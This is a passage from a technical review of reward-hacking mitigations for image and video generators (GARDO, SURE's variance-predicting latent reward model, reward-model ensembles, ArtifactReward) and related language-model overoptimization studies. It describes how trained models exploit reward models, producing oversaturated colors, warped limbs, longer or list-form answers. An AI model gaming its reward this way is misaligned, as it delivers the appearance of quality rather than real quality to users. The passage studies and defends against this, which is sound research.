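GARDO's advantage is clearer with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the velocity prediction without calculating step probabilities. After 400 steps, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. A uniform penalty of the same nominal strength reached only 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPSv3, even after 1,200 steps. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that its adaptive KL penalty also reduces reward hacking with DiffusionNFT, so other changes to the penalty may work too.

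He and colleagues also trained the larger FLUX.1-dev on the preference model HPSv2. In their charts, GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and did better on the other scores. On the ten-object test, GARDO got 38% right, compared with 28% for training without any penalty. The diversity bonus is a more likely cause of that gain than looser restraint, which can't explain it because the other run had no restraint. In a toy problem where a small network had to find several high-reward clusters of points, adding only the bonus let the network find the cluster that the original model rarely produced.

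### How much of this comes from the gate

No experiment in the paper isolates the gate. The version without the diversity bonus still has both the gate and the moving reference. In the GenEval runs, training without a penalty lost 2.97 points of HPSv3, and this version avoided 1.88 of them, or 63%. For PickScore, it avoided 38% of the loss. The two parts help together, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

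The moving reference alone could explain the faster learning, since the penalty drops to zero at every reset. The penalty's lower average strength, 0.004 instead of 0.01, would also speed up learning. Resets allow the generator to drift, so it is harder to credit them with protecting image quality, and the gate may well contribute there. The paper also shows flagged images with a high proxy reward and low scores elsewhere, but these are weak evidence for the gate because it selects images for almost exactly that pattern.

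Research on language models offers some support for selective restraint. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared uniform KL penalties of various strengths with a method that suppresses only the updates for which the reward model seems unreliable. The selective method reached the highest peak on the "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality. However, it weakens the unreliable updates, whereas GARDO leaves them at full strength and adds a penalty.

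A simpler approach is to add the auxiliary models' scores to the reward. He and colleagues tried this with weights of 0.8 for the text reader and 0.1 for each of the other two, and text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. But the scores are on different scales, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean a small influence. Rescaling each reward within the group before adding them, as Ban and colleagues did, would have made the comparison fairer.

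As of May 2026, He and colleagues' project page still cited only the 2025 preprint. The most useful addition to the preprint would be a run that keeps the moving reference but penalizes a random 10% of the images at the same strength. A second run could penalize all images equally with $\beta = 0.004$, and a third could keep the gate but fix the reference. At the reported 49 seconds per step on eight A800 GPUs, a 600-step run with the text reader takes about eight hours. If random selection preserved the HPSv3 score as well as the gate does, GARDO wouldn't need the auxiliary models.

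## SURE: a reward model that predicts its own variance

GARDO uses two other reward models to flag suspicious images. SURE, a preprint from August 2026, needs only one, because its reward model predicts a variance along with each score. During fine-tuning, SURE gives more weight to images with lower predicted variance. Generators trained with SURE score higher than those trained with its closest predecessor, DiNa-LRM. But the two methods differ in both their reward models and their weights, and none of the paper's main experiments changes only the weights.

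### Two forerunners

A preference model usually learns from pairs of images made for the same prompt, where people have picked the better one. If the two images have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that people prefer image 1 is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. *HPSv3* replaces each score with a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and averages the sigmoid over the possible score differences:

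$$P(1 \succ 2) = \mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

If the means differ by 2 and the variances are zero, the probability is 0.88. If the variances add up to 4, it drops to about 0.78. The model can therefore rank one image higher while remaining uncertain. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced this loss earlier for language models.

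Training HPSv3 to predict variance raised its accuracy over the ordinary loss by 0.6 points on the paper's own test set and by 2.2 points on PickScore's. The larger gain makes sense if the variance accounts for inconsistent labels, because PickScore's labels come from individual users, while panels of 9 to 19 annotators labeled most of the HPSv3 team's own comparisons. However, the paper's image-refinement procedure picks images using only HPSv3's score, so the variance plays no part in deciding which scores to trust.

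*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang et al., ICML 2026) presents DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores noisy latents directly, without decoding them into pixels. It uses part of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to extract features from the latent and the prompt, and a small added network turns these into a score. A fine-tuning step with DiNa-LRM used 51.4% less peak memory than one with HPSv3. Unlike the reward models in ControlNet++ and Ctrl-U, DiNa-LRM trains on noisy latents from the start.

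It wasn't the first reward model to do so. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) trained one called LRM with the ordinary sigmoid formula. DiNa-LRM's addition is a variance that grows with the noise level $t$, which runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise:

$$v_0(t) = 2t^2 + 0.01, \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{2\,v_0(t)}}\right).$$

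Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$. A score difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.98 at $t=0.1$ but only 0.62 at $t=0.8$, where most of the picture is hidden. Replacing a constant variance with this one raised average accuracy on four test sets from 70.68% to 71.49%, though nearly all of the gain came from one set.

DiNa-LRM assigns the same variance to every latent at a given noise level, whether it shows a clear portrait or an ambiguous tangle of limbs. Scoring each latent several times with fresh noise, as Ctrl-U does, wouldn't help much. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs with ten noise draws each, and at $t=0.4$ only 2.3% of decisions on average differed from the majority decision for their pair. Yet the model gets about a quarter of the pairs in that test set wrong, so most of its mistakes must persist when the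 noise changes.

### A variance learned from right and wrong rankings

SURE's reward model keeps the noise-dependent variance and adds a part that depends on the individual latent and its prompt. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, have the network output two numbers for each latent $i$: a mean score $\mu_i$ and a number $a_i$. The total variance is

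$$v_i = v_0(t) + \ln(1+e^{a_i}),$$

apart from a tiny constant. The logarithm turns any $a_i$ into a positive number. This learned part is the residual variance.

Write $+$ for the image that people preferred and $-$ for the other one. The difference between their mean scores is $m=\mu_+-\mu_-$, and the sum of their variances is $S=v_++v_-$. The predicted probability of the human choice, and the loss for one pair, are

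$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt S}\right), \qquad \ell = -\ln p .$$

Nobody has to label how uncertain a comparison is. The loss itself shows how the variance should change. With $q=m/\sqrt S$ and $\varphi$ for the density of the standard normal distribution,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S} = \frac{\varphi(q)}{\Phi(q)}\cdot\frac{m}{2S^{3/2}} .$$

Everything on the right except $m$ is positive, so the sign depends only on whether the ranking is right.

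| Score difference $m$ | Loss at $S=1$ | Loss at $S=4$ | Gradient at $S=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right ranking) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| −1 (wrong ranking) | 1.84 | 1.18 | −0.76 |

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the variance after a correct ranking, which makes the prediction more confident, and raises it after a wrong one, which moves the probability toward one half. In this example, the gradient is about five times as large after the wrong ranking.

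Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of pairs ranked correctly. Suppose that for some kind of image, the ranking is correct 75% of the time when the scores differ by 1. The loss is then lowest when $\Phi(1/\sqrt S)=0.75$, which gives $S\approx2.2$. If the ranking is correct only half the time, no finite $S$ minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as $S$ grows.

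### Which of the two images is uncertain?

A single comparison can't show which picture caused a ranking mistake, because the loss depends on the two variances only through their sum. Variances of 0.2 and 1.8 give the same loss as 1 and 1. If the model ranks a clear picture of a dog and a confusing picture of a dog the wrong way round, the loss pushes both variances up equally. The gradients on the network's raw outputs $a_+$ and $a_-$ can differ, but only because the conversion to a variance is steeper for larger values.

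Comparisons with other images can determine each image's own variance. Suppose there are enough human choices to determine the summed variance of each pair among images A, B and C: 1.2 for A and B, 1.3 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. Then A's variance must be $(1.2+1.3-0.5)/2 = 1.0$, which leaves 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. Real datasets rarely have so many choices for one image, but the network uses the same weights for every image, so it can learn about one image from comparisons involving similar images.

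Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the network can learn which prompts lead to unpredictable choices without learning which images are hard to judge. If the predicted variance mostly reflects the prompt, then in a fine-tuning batch with many prompts, SURE's weights will favor prompts with predictable choices rather than images that are easier to judge. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the variance comes from the prompt and how much from the images.

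### Stopping the variance from growing

The loss for a wrongly ranked pair falls toward $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ as the variance grows, so the model can lower this loss by predicting a larger variance instead of correcting the ranking. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a paper about ranking short videos, describes the same shortcut and adds a penalty on large uncertainty.

SURE adds three terms to the loss. For one pair, before weighting, they are

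$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \tfrac12(\ln v_+ + \ln v_-), \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\ m_0-m), \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \tfrac12(\mu_+^2+\mu_-^2).$$

The variance term penalizes large variances, as the logarithm does in Kendall and Gal's loss. The margin term pushes the preferred image's score at least $m_0$ above the other image's. The anchor term keeps the scores near zero, which is needed because adding 100 to both wouldn't change the predicted preference.

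Removing these terms had a large effect on how often the reward model agreed with people:

| Loss | Average accuracy on four test sets |
|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 52.00% |
| Without the variance term | 68.72% |
| Without the margin term | 71.41% |
| Without the anchor term | 71.58% |
| All terms | 73.54% |

With the preference loss alone, the model does barely better than guessing. A large variance would explain this, because it also weakens the training signal for the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\varphi(q)/(\Phi(q)\sqrt S)$. When the two scores are equal, its size is 0.80 for $S=1$ but only 0.08 for $S=100$. The model could raise its variance early in training, while half its rankings are wrong, and then learn very slowly. HPSv3 also learns its variance from a preference loss alone and works well, so this failure can't be inevitable and may depend on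 details of SURE's design or training.

As a side effect, the variance term pushes SURE's predicted variances below the level at which its predicted probabilities would match the share of correct rankings. How far below depends on the term's weight. The variances are therefore more useful for comparing images than as literal estimates of error.

The margin term is a separate ranking loss that a large variance can't weaken. Without it, SURE's reward model reaches 71.41%, almost the same as the 71.49% DiNa-LRM reaches with the same base generator. So the individual variances alone don't seem to make the scores more accurate, at least on this base. Adding the margin and anchor terms to DiNa-LRM would show whether those terms help without the learned variance.

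With all its terms, SURE beats DiNa-LRM on each of the three generators that Li and colleagues used as a base:

| Base generator | DiNa-LRM | SURE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71.49% | 73.54% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 70.17% | 70.70% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 69.87% | 72.17% |

The comparison leaves out DiNa-LRM's better setting, which combines features from three noise levels. With that setting, DiNa-LRM reaches 72.48% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which halves SURE's lead. More than half of the original lead on that model comes from one test set, GenAI-Bench, where accuracy rises from 68.43% to 73.26%. On HPSv3's test set, the difference is only 0.07 points. The HPSv3 reward model, which works on decoded images, is still more accurate on average, at 74.84%.

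### From variances to weights

Once the reward model is trained, SURE freezes it and uses it to fine-tune the generator. The generator starts from noise, and at selected denoising steps the method does the following:

1. Treat the current latent as fixed, so that no gradient flows into earlier steps.
2. Run the generator once and take one denoising step.
3. Score the new latent with the reward model, which returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $V$.
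4. Multiply the mean by a weight based on $V$, and send the gradient back through this one step only.

Since each gradient stays within one step, the method doesn't have to store the whole denoising process, and it can give feedback at several noise levels. A scoring error at one of these levels can produce a bad update to the generator even if the reward model would have scored the finished image accurately.

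The weight starts from the inverse standard deviation, $\rho = 1/\sqrt V$, which Li and colleagues call the reliability. For each denoising step, they divide it by the average reliability $\bar\rho$ of the images in the batch. The weight is then

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_p \min\!\big(\max(\rho/\bar\rho - 1,\ 0),\ B_p\big).$$

Every image gets the base weight, and images with above-average reliability get a bonus. The parameter $\lambda_p$ sets the size of the bonus, and the cap $B_p$ stops a few very confident scores from dominating the update.

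Suppose two images have variances of 0.25 and 1. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, so their reliabilities are 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5. Dividing each reliability by the average gives 1.33 and 0.67, so only the first image gets extra weight. If $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda_p$ are both 1 and the cap is above 0.33, the weights are 1.33 and 1. If $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is 0 instead, the weights are 0.33 and 0, and the second image gives the generator no feedback at this step.

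SURE detaches the reliability, so the generator can't reduce its loss by making its images harder to judge, as Ctrl-U's published loss allows.

Comparing images only within one denoising step is sensible too. Otherwise, nearly clean latents would get most of the weight because they contain less noise. The shared variance $v_0(t)$ still affects the weights by making the reliabilities more alike at high noise levels. For two images with residual variances of 0.1 and 0.4, using DiNa-LRM's formula for the shared part, the ratio for the more reliable image is 1.29 at $t=0.1$ but only 1.05 at $t=0.8$. The more reliable image therefore gets almost no extra weight at high noise levels, where images are hardest to judge.

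SURE favors the most certain scores, but it gives the same weight to all scores with below-average reliability. If we add a third image with a variance of 100 to the two in the example, the average reliability falls to 1.03. The images with variances of 1 and 100 both have ratios below 1, so they get the same weight.

A more serious weakness is that the weights are relative. If the generator drifts toward unfamiliar pictures and the variances rise from 0.25 and 1 to 25 and 100, the ratios are still 1.33 and 0.67. SURE can still favor the better feedback within a batch, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of feedback, even though every score has become much less certain. BRAID's penalty would grow in this situation and push the generator back toward familiar images.

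### Does the variance find the mistakes?

Li and colleagues tested the residual variance on 2,000 pairs. It averaged 0.2142 for pairs the reward model ranked wrongly, 24.26% higher than the 0.1724 for pairs it ranked correctly. Its AUROC for detecting wrong rankings was 0.694, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Accuracy was 79.40% on all the pairs and 90.10% on the half with the lowest variance, so it must have been about 68.7% on the other half, which contained roughly three quarters of the mistakes. This separation is useful, but the size of the score difference might achieve something similar, because pairs with nearly equal scores are easy to rank wrongly. The paper's main results don't compare the two signals.

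The pairs had also been in the training data, and the paper calls the test "an in-distribution diagnostic rather than held-out calibration". This is an important limitation because training directly raises the variance on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and lowers it on the others, so some of the difference on these pairs is almost guaranteed. New images would be a much better test, especially images from a generator that has already had a lot of reward training.

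The variance also tracked how confident people were in their choices. In one of two test conditions, the rank correlation was 0.796, and the average residual variance was 0.2367 for the least confident choices and 0.0670 for the most confident. This suggests the network has learned which comparisons people find difficult. In Kendall and Gal's terms, that is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty, and in their depth experiments, aleatoric uncertainty didn't rise on unfamiliar images. If people consistently prefer a certain style, the variance can be low even when the generator overuses that style.

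Research on language models offers another reason to be cautious about using the variance alone. Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation means little unless we know how far apart the scores are. They measure an answer's uncertainty by the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other answers. For two distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the overlap is $e^{-d^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. With $\sigma=1$, it is 0.97 when the means are 0.5 apart and almost zero when they are 10 apart.

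When Sun and colleagues subtracted this overlap from the reward, the language model's best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% with an ordinary reward model. Subtracting the standard deviation instead worked less well. SURE uses the standard deviation to set weights rather than as a penalty, so this result may not apply to it, but an overlap-based weight would be easy to try.

The average variances also give a rough estimate of the weights' effect. At $t=0.4$, DiNa-LRM's formula gives a shared variance of 0.33. Adding the average residual variances brings the totals to 0.502 for right rankings and 0.544 for wrong ones. If two images had these variances, the ratio for the more reliable one would be 1.02. With $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda_p$ both at 1, it would get 2% more weight, which is very little protection. Individual images differ more than these averages, and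 with a base weight of zero, even a small difference could fully exclude the less reliable image. The effect of SURE's uncertainty estimate therefore depends heavily on $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda_p$.

### Fine-tuned image generators

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three generators and scored the results with HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore. Each cell gives the scores in that order.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image-Turbo | FLUX.1-dev |
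|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2890 / 1.068 / 22.40 | 0.2817 / 0.8644 / 22.48 | 0.2920 / 0.8566 / 22.36 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.3024 / 1.112 / 22.46 | 0.2886 / 0.1022 / 22.28 | 0.3127 / 0.9882 / 22.18 |
| LPO | 0.2944 / 1.045 / 22.34 | 0.2848 / 0.8783 / 22.03 | 0.2848 / 0.8783 / 22.03 |
| ViPO | 0.3223 / 1.318 / 22.71 | 0.3018 / 1.115 / 22.72 | 0.3025 / 0.9513 / 22.51 |
| DiNa-LRM | 0.3146 / 1.200 / 22.61 | 0.2992 / 0.9187 / 22.54 | 0.3102 / 1.093 / 22.47 |
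| SURE | 0.3375 / 1.370 / 22.73 | 0.3294 / 1.265 / 22.77 | 0.3351 / 1.126 / 22.49 |

LPO is the fine-tuning method that uses LRM, and ViPO turns a single score into separate feedback for different parts of the picture. SURE comes first in eight of the nine comparisons, and ViPO is slightly ahead in the ninth, PickScore for FLUX.1-dev.

The table has at least one error. LPO's three scores are identical for Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, which is very unlikely for two different generators, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Flow-GRPO's ImageReward score of 0.1022 on Z-Image-Turbo also looks like it has a misplaced decimal point. Neither problem affects the comparison between SURE and DiNa-LRM, but both make the table less trustworthy.

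That comparison matters most for judging the uncertainty estimate, but the two methods differ in several ways. SURE's reward model is more accurate, possibly because of the margin term. SURE may also give feedback at more denoising steps. Liu and colleagues passed the gradient only through the end of the denoising process in their fine-tuning experiments, and if the baseline kept that design, feedback at more noise levels could explain part of SURE's lead. The weights are a third possible cause, but the main experiments don't isolate their effect.

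A direct test of the uncertainty weighting would keep SURE's reward model and denoising steps but give every image the same weight. That weight should equal the average in the full method, because the bonus for reliable images also increases the total feedback. In the two-image example with $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda_p$ at 1, the average weight is 1.17, so a run with all weights set to 1 would weaken the reward as well as remove the uncertainty estimate. Repeating the fine-tuning runs would also help, since the averages over three random seeds cover the tests of the reward model but not the fine-tuned image generators.

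The reward-hacking curves also don't isolate the effect of the weights. With DiNa-LRM, the optimized reward kept rising after the HPSv3 score had begun to fall. With SURE, the two rose together for longer and ended higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weights reducing harmful updates, but the two runs optimize different reward models, and a more accurate one could delay reward hacking without weighting.

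Liu and colleagues had already seen DiNa-LRM fail in a long reinforcement-learning run. After 780 steps, the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't asked for, and many pictures drifted toward an anime style. The reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. SURE's weights would reduce this problem only if the added people also raised the predicted variance. There would be little reason to expect that if the training comparisons consistently favored pictures with people.

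### The same weights on video

SURE applies the same weighting rule to video, with a reward model built on the video generator Wan2.1. The reward model matched human preferences on 72.31% of 820 pairs from one test set, compared with 72.03% for VisionReward, a widely used model that works on decoded video. The difference is about two pairs, so the models are effectively tied. On a second test set, SURE's lead was only 0.06 points.

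The fine-tuned generator did better. On VBench, a benchmark that scores videos on many separate qualities, its total rose from 0.8092 to 0.8357. The best competing methods, VideoDPO and HY-PRFL, are both listed at 0.8248. Those two totals appear too high, because in the other four rows the total is 80% of the quality score plus 20% of the semantic score. That formula would give VideoDPO 0.8193 and HY-PRFL 0.8181, making SURE's lead 0.0164 instead of 0.0109.

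Much of the improvement is in following the prompt. The score for spatial relations rose from 0.7294 to 0.8621, and the score for showing several requested objects together rose from 0.6996 to 0.8041. These gains are more convincing than higher scores from preference models because VBench tests specific properties of the video. HY-PRFL is the most informative comparison because it also trains with a latent reward model and no decoding, but without an uncertainty estimate. However, its reward model and the way it sends gradients through the denoising process also differ, so the video results can't isolate the effect of the weights either.

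## When reward models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between predictions can reveal an error only when some of them don't make it. Ctrl-U gives full weight to a pixel that the reward model gets wrong in the same way on both images it compares. Similarly, if all members of an ensemble overrate the same kind of picture, the ensemble misses the error.

### Spread and shared bias

Suppose $k$ reward models give an image the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with mean $\mu$, and the true reward is $r^*$. The average squared error of the models splits exactly into two parts:

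$$\frac1k\sum_{i}(r_i-r^*)^2 \;=\; \frac1k\sum_{i}(r_i-\mu)^2 \;+\; (\mu-r^*)^2 .$$

The average squared error of a set of reward models is the sum of their spread and the square of their shared bias. The spread is the variance of their scores, which a disagreement penalty subtracts. The shared bias is the amount by which the models are wrong on average. Calculating the spread requires only the scores, but calculating the bias also requires the true reward.

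| | Scores | Mean | True reward | Spread | Squared bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.257 |
| Image B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The mean score is correct for image B and far too high for image A, but the models disagree nine times as much about B. Penalizing disagreement therefore makes the ranking error worse. A scores 0.2 higher than B on the mean, 0.25 higher after subtracting the variance, and 0.4 higher on the lowest score. Suppose the reference generator makes both images equally often and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$. The fully optimized generator would make A about 7 times as often as B with the mean, 13 times with the variance penalty, and 55 times with the lowest score. With the true reward, it would make B 20 times as often as A.

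Adding more models helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has mean zero and variance $s^2$ over many images, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If five reward models each have error variance $s^2$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has variance $0.6s^2$. Adding infinitely many models would only lower this to $0.5s^2$. The expected spread among the five is $0.4s^2$. If the correlation is 0.9, the spread falls to $0.08s^2$ while the variance of the average's error rises to $0.92s^2$. A higher correlation therefore makes the ensemble look more reliable when it is actually less reliable.

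### Defects that image reward models miss

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* looked for shared errors by training one image generator, Janus-Pro, on four rewards. These were HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model that checks whether the picture fits the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

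Most of the side effects depended on the reward. HPS led to oversaturated colors, and the generator's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes built around the requested objects. But every reward, including the combination, produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

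The researchers then tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and people had labeled one as clean and the other as containing artifacts. A reward model got 1 point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The last row shows the paper's own reward model.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
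|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would score 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. MANIQA and the aesthetic scorer scored more than two standard errors below 0.5, so they seem to rate damaged pictures higher. The aesthetic scorer is one of the two models GARDO uses to flag suspicious images.

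ORM and Grounding DINO, by contrast, gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three quarters of the time. Training on these models probably doesn't reward artifacts directly, but it does little to prevent them as the generator learns easier ways to satisfy the object detector or the prompt check.

The table doesn't show how often the models fail on the same pair. If their errors were independent, a combination of the better ones could be fairly accurate, and a simple vote on the 202 pairs would have tested this. The evidence for a shared error comes mainly from the training runs, where artifacts still appeared when the generator was trained to score well on both HPS and Grounding DINO.

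### A reward for one specific defect

ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. If they are 0.2 and 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

An automatic procedure improves the question while the model's weights stay fixed. It collects images that the current question gets wrong, has a language model suggest why and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the human labels. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure needs only about 200 labeled images. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the 202 test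 pairs were separate from those images, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised the pictures' realism scores on the WISE benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o. These results are for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Each cell gives the score without and with ArtifactReward. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the picture.

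| Training reward | Realism | Fit to the prompt | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.242 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

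Adding one reward for the missing quality improved realism more than combining several general rewards. HPS with ArtifactReward reached a realism score of 0.576, compared with 0.495 for the four rewards in T2I-R1. Aesthetic quality fell in every setting that included HPS, probably because the colors became less vivid.

The same table complicates the claim that the ordinary rewards make pictures unrealistic, since all of them raised the smaller model's realism score above its original 0.355. For the 7-billion-parameter version, HPS lowered the score from 0.547 to 0.475 and Grounding DINO to 0.517, but the other three settings raised it. GPT-4o may overlook some artifacts, or other improvements may outweigh them. On another benchmark, EvalAlign, training on the ordinary rewards barely changed the smaller model's score for faithfulness to reality, from 0.764 to between 0.756 and 0.784. Adding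 ArtifactReward raised it to between 0.876 and 0.930. Both benchmarks use models as judges, so a human comparison would make the result much stronger.

### Language models with a known true reward

Bias shared by image reward models is hard to measure because nobody has the true reward. Researchers working on language models can substitute a large "gold" reward model for the true reward and use it to label the training data for smaller ones.

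*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five small reward models on these labels. The models differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

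The scores of five reward models can be combined by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In experiments with best-of-$n$ sampling and correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When some labels were flipped, the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean showed overoptimization as $n$ grew, while the two more conservative rules did not. Four or five models worked noticeably better than three.

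The conservative rules worked by keeping the language model where the reward models agreed. During reinforcement learning with flipped labels, the variance among the five reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on their mean reward, but only 20% with the variance penalty. Agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy in this experiment. That may be partly because random label flips don't favor any particular kind of answer, so they are unlikely to lead the models to the same mistake. Human preferences can be consistently misleading. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, for example, all five models would learn the same bias.

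### Where an ensemble gets its diversity

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also tested which differences between reward models are useful. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task, so they could build ensembles from different pretraining runs or from different fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model.

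On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the answer scored it higher than models from other runs, so they shared some of its errors. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. These results support using disagreement as a warning, as long as the ensemble is diverse enough.

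Ensembles from different pretraining runs did better. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the largest reward models gave these win rates over the starting model with best-of-$n$ sampling:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90% |

How they combined the scores mattered less. The mean usually performed as well as the more conservative rules, or nearly as well, unlike in the 2023 experiments with flipped labels.

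Even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues identified by hand. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were in list form, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for mistakes. The individual reward models gave higher scores to the same changes, so averaging the scores didn't help.

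Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Penalizing disagreement may not fix this. Suppose three reward models raise their scores by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for each additional sentence. For ten additional sentences, the rewards are 9, 10 and 11, and subtracting their standard deviation from the mean leaves 9.2. For twenty, the same calculation gives 18.4. The models disagree more about the longer answer, but the penalty removes only about 8% of the reward at any length, so training still favors the longest answer.

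The evaluator can also share the reward models' bias. Scoring the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences revealed less reward hacking than comparing the answers with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences. The image experiments carry the same risk when they evaluate a generator with a model related to its reward model.

### Ten heads on one network

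Later work has refined how training uses the variance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make the KL penalty stronger for answers on which reward models disagree. If an answer $y$ has a mean reward $R$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal language model produces it with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}\right).$$

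If two answers both have a reward of 1 but have variances of 0.5 and 2, then with $\beta = 1$ the exponential is 7.4 for the more certain answer and 1.6 for the other. If both rewards are −1 instead, the exponentials are 0.14 and 0.61, so the uncertain answer gets the larger value. Which answer the formula ranks higher therefore depends on where the reward scale has its zero, much as it does when a reward is multiplied by an uncertainty weight.

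The same researchers avoid this problem in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), which they have since revised. They first subtract a baseline $c$, a weighted average of the rewards for the prompt's answers, and then divide by the variance:

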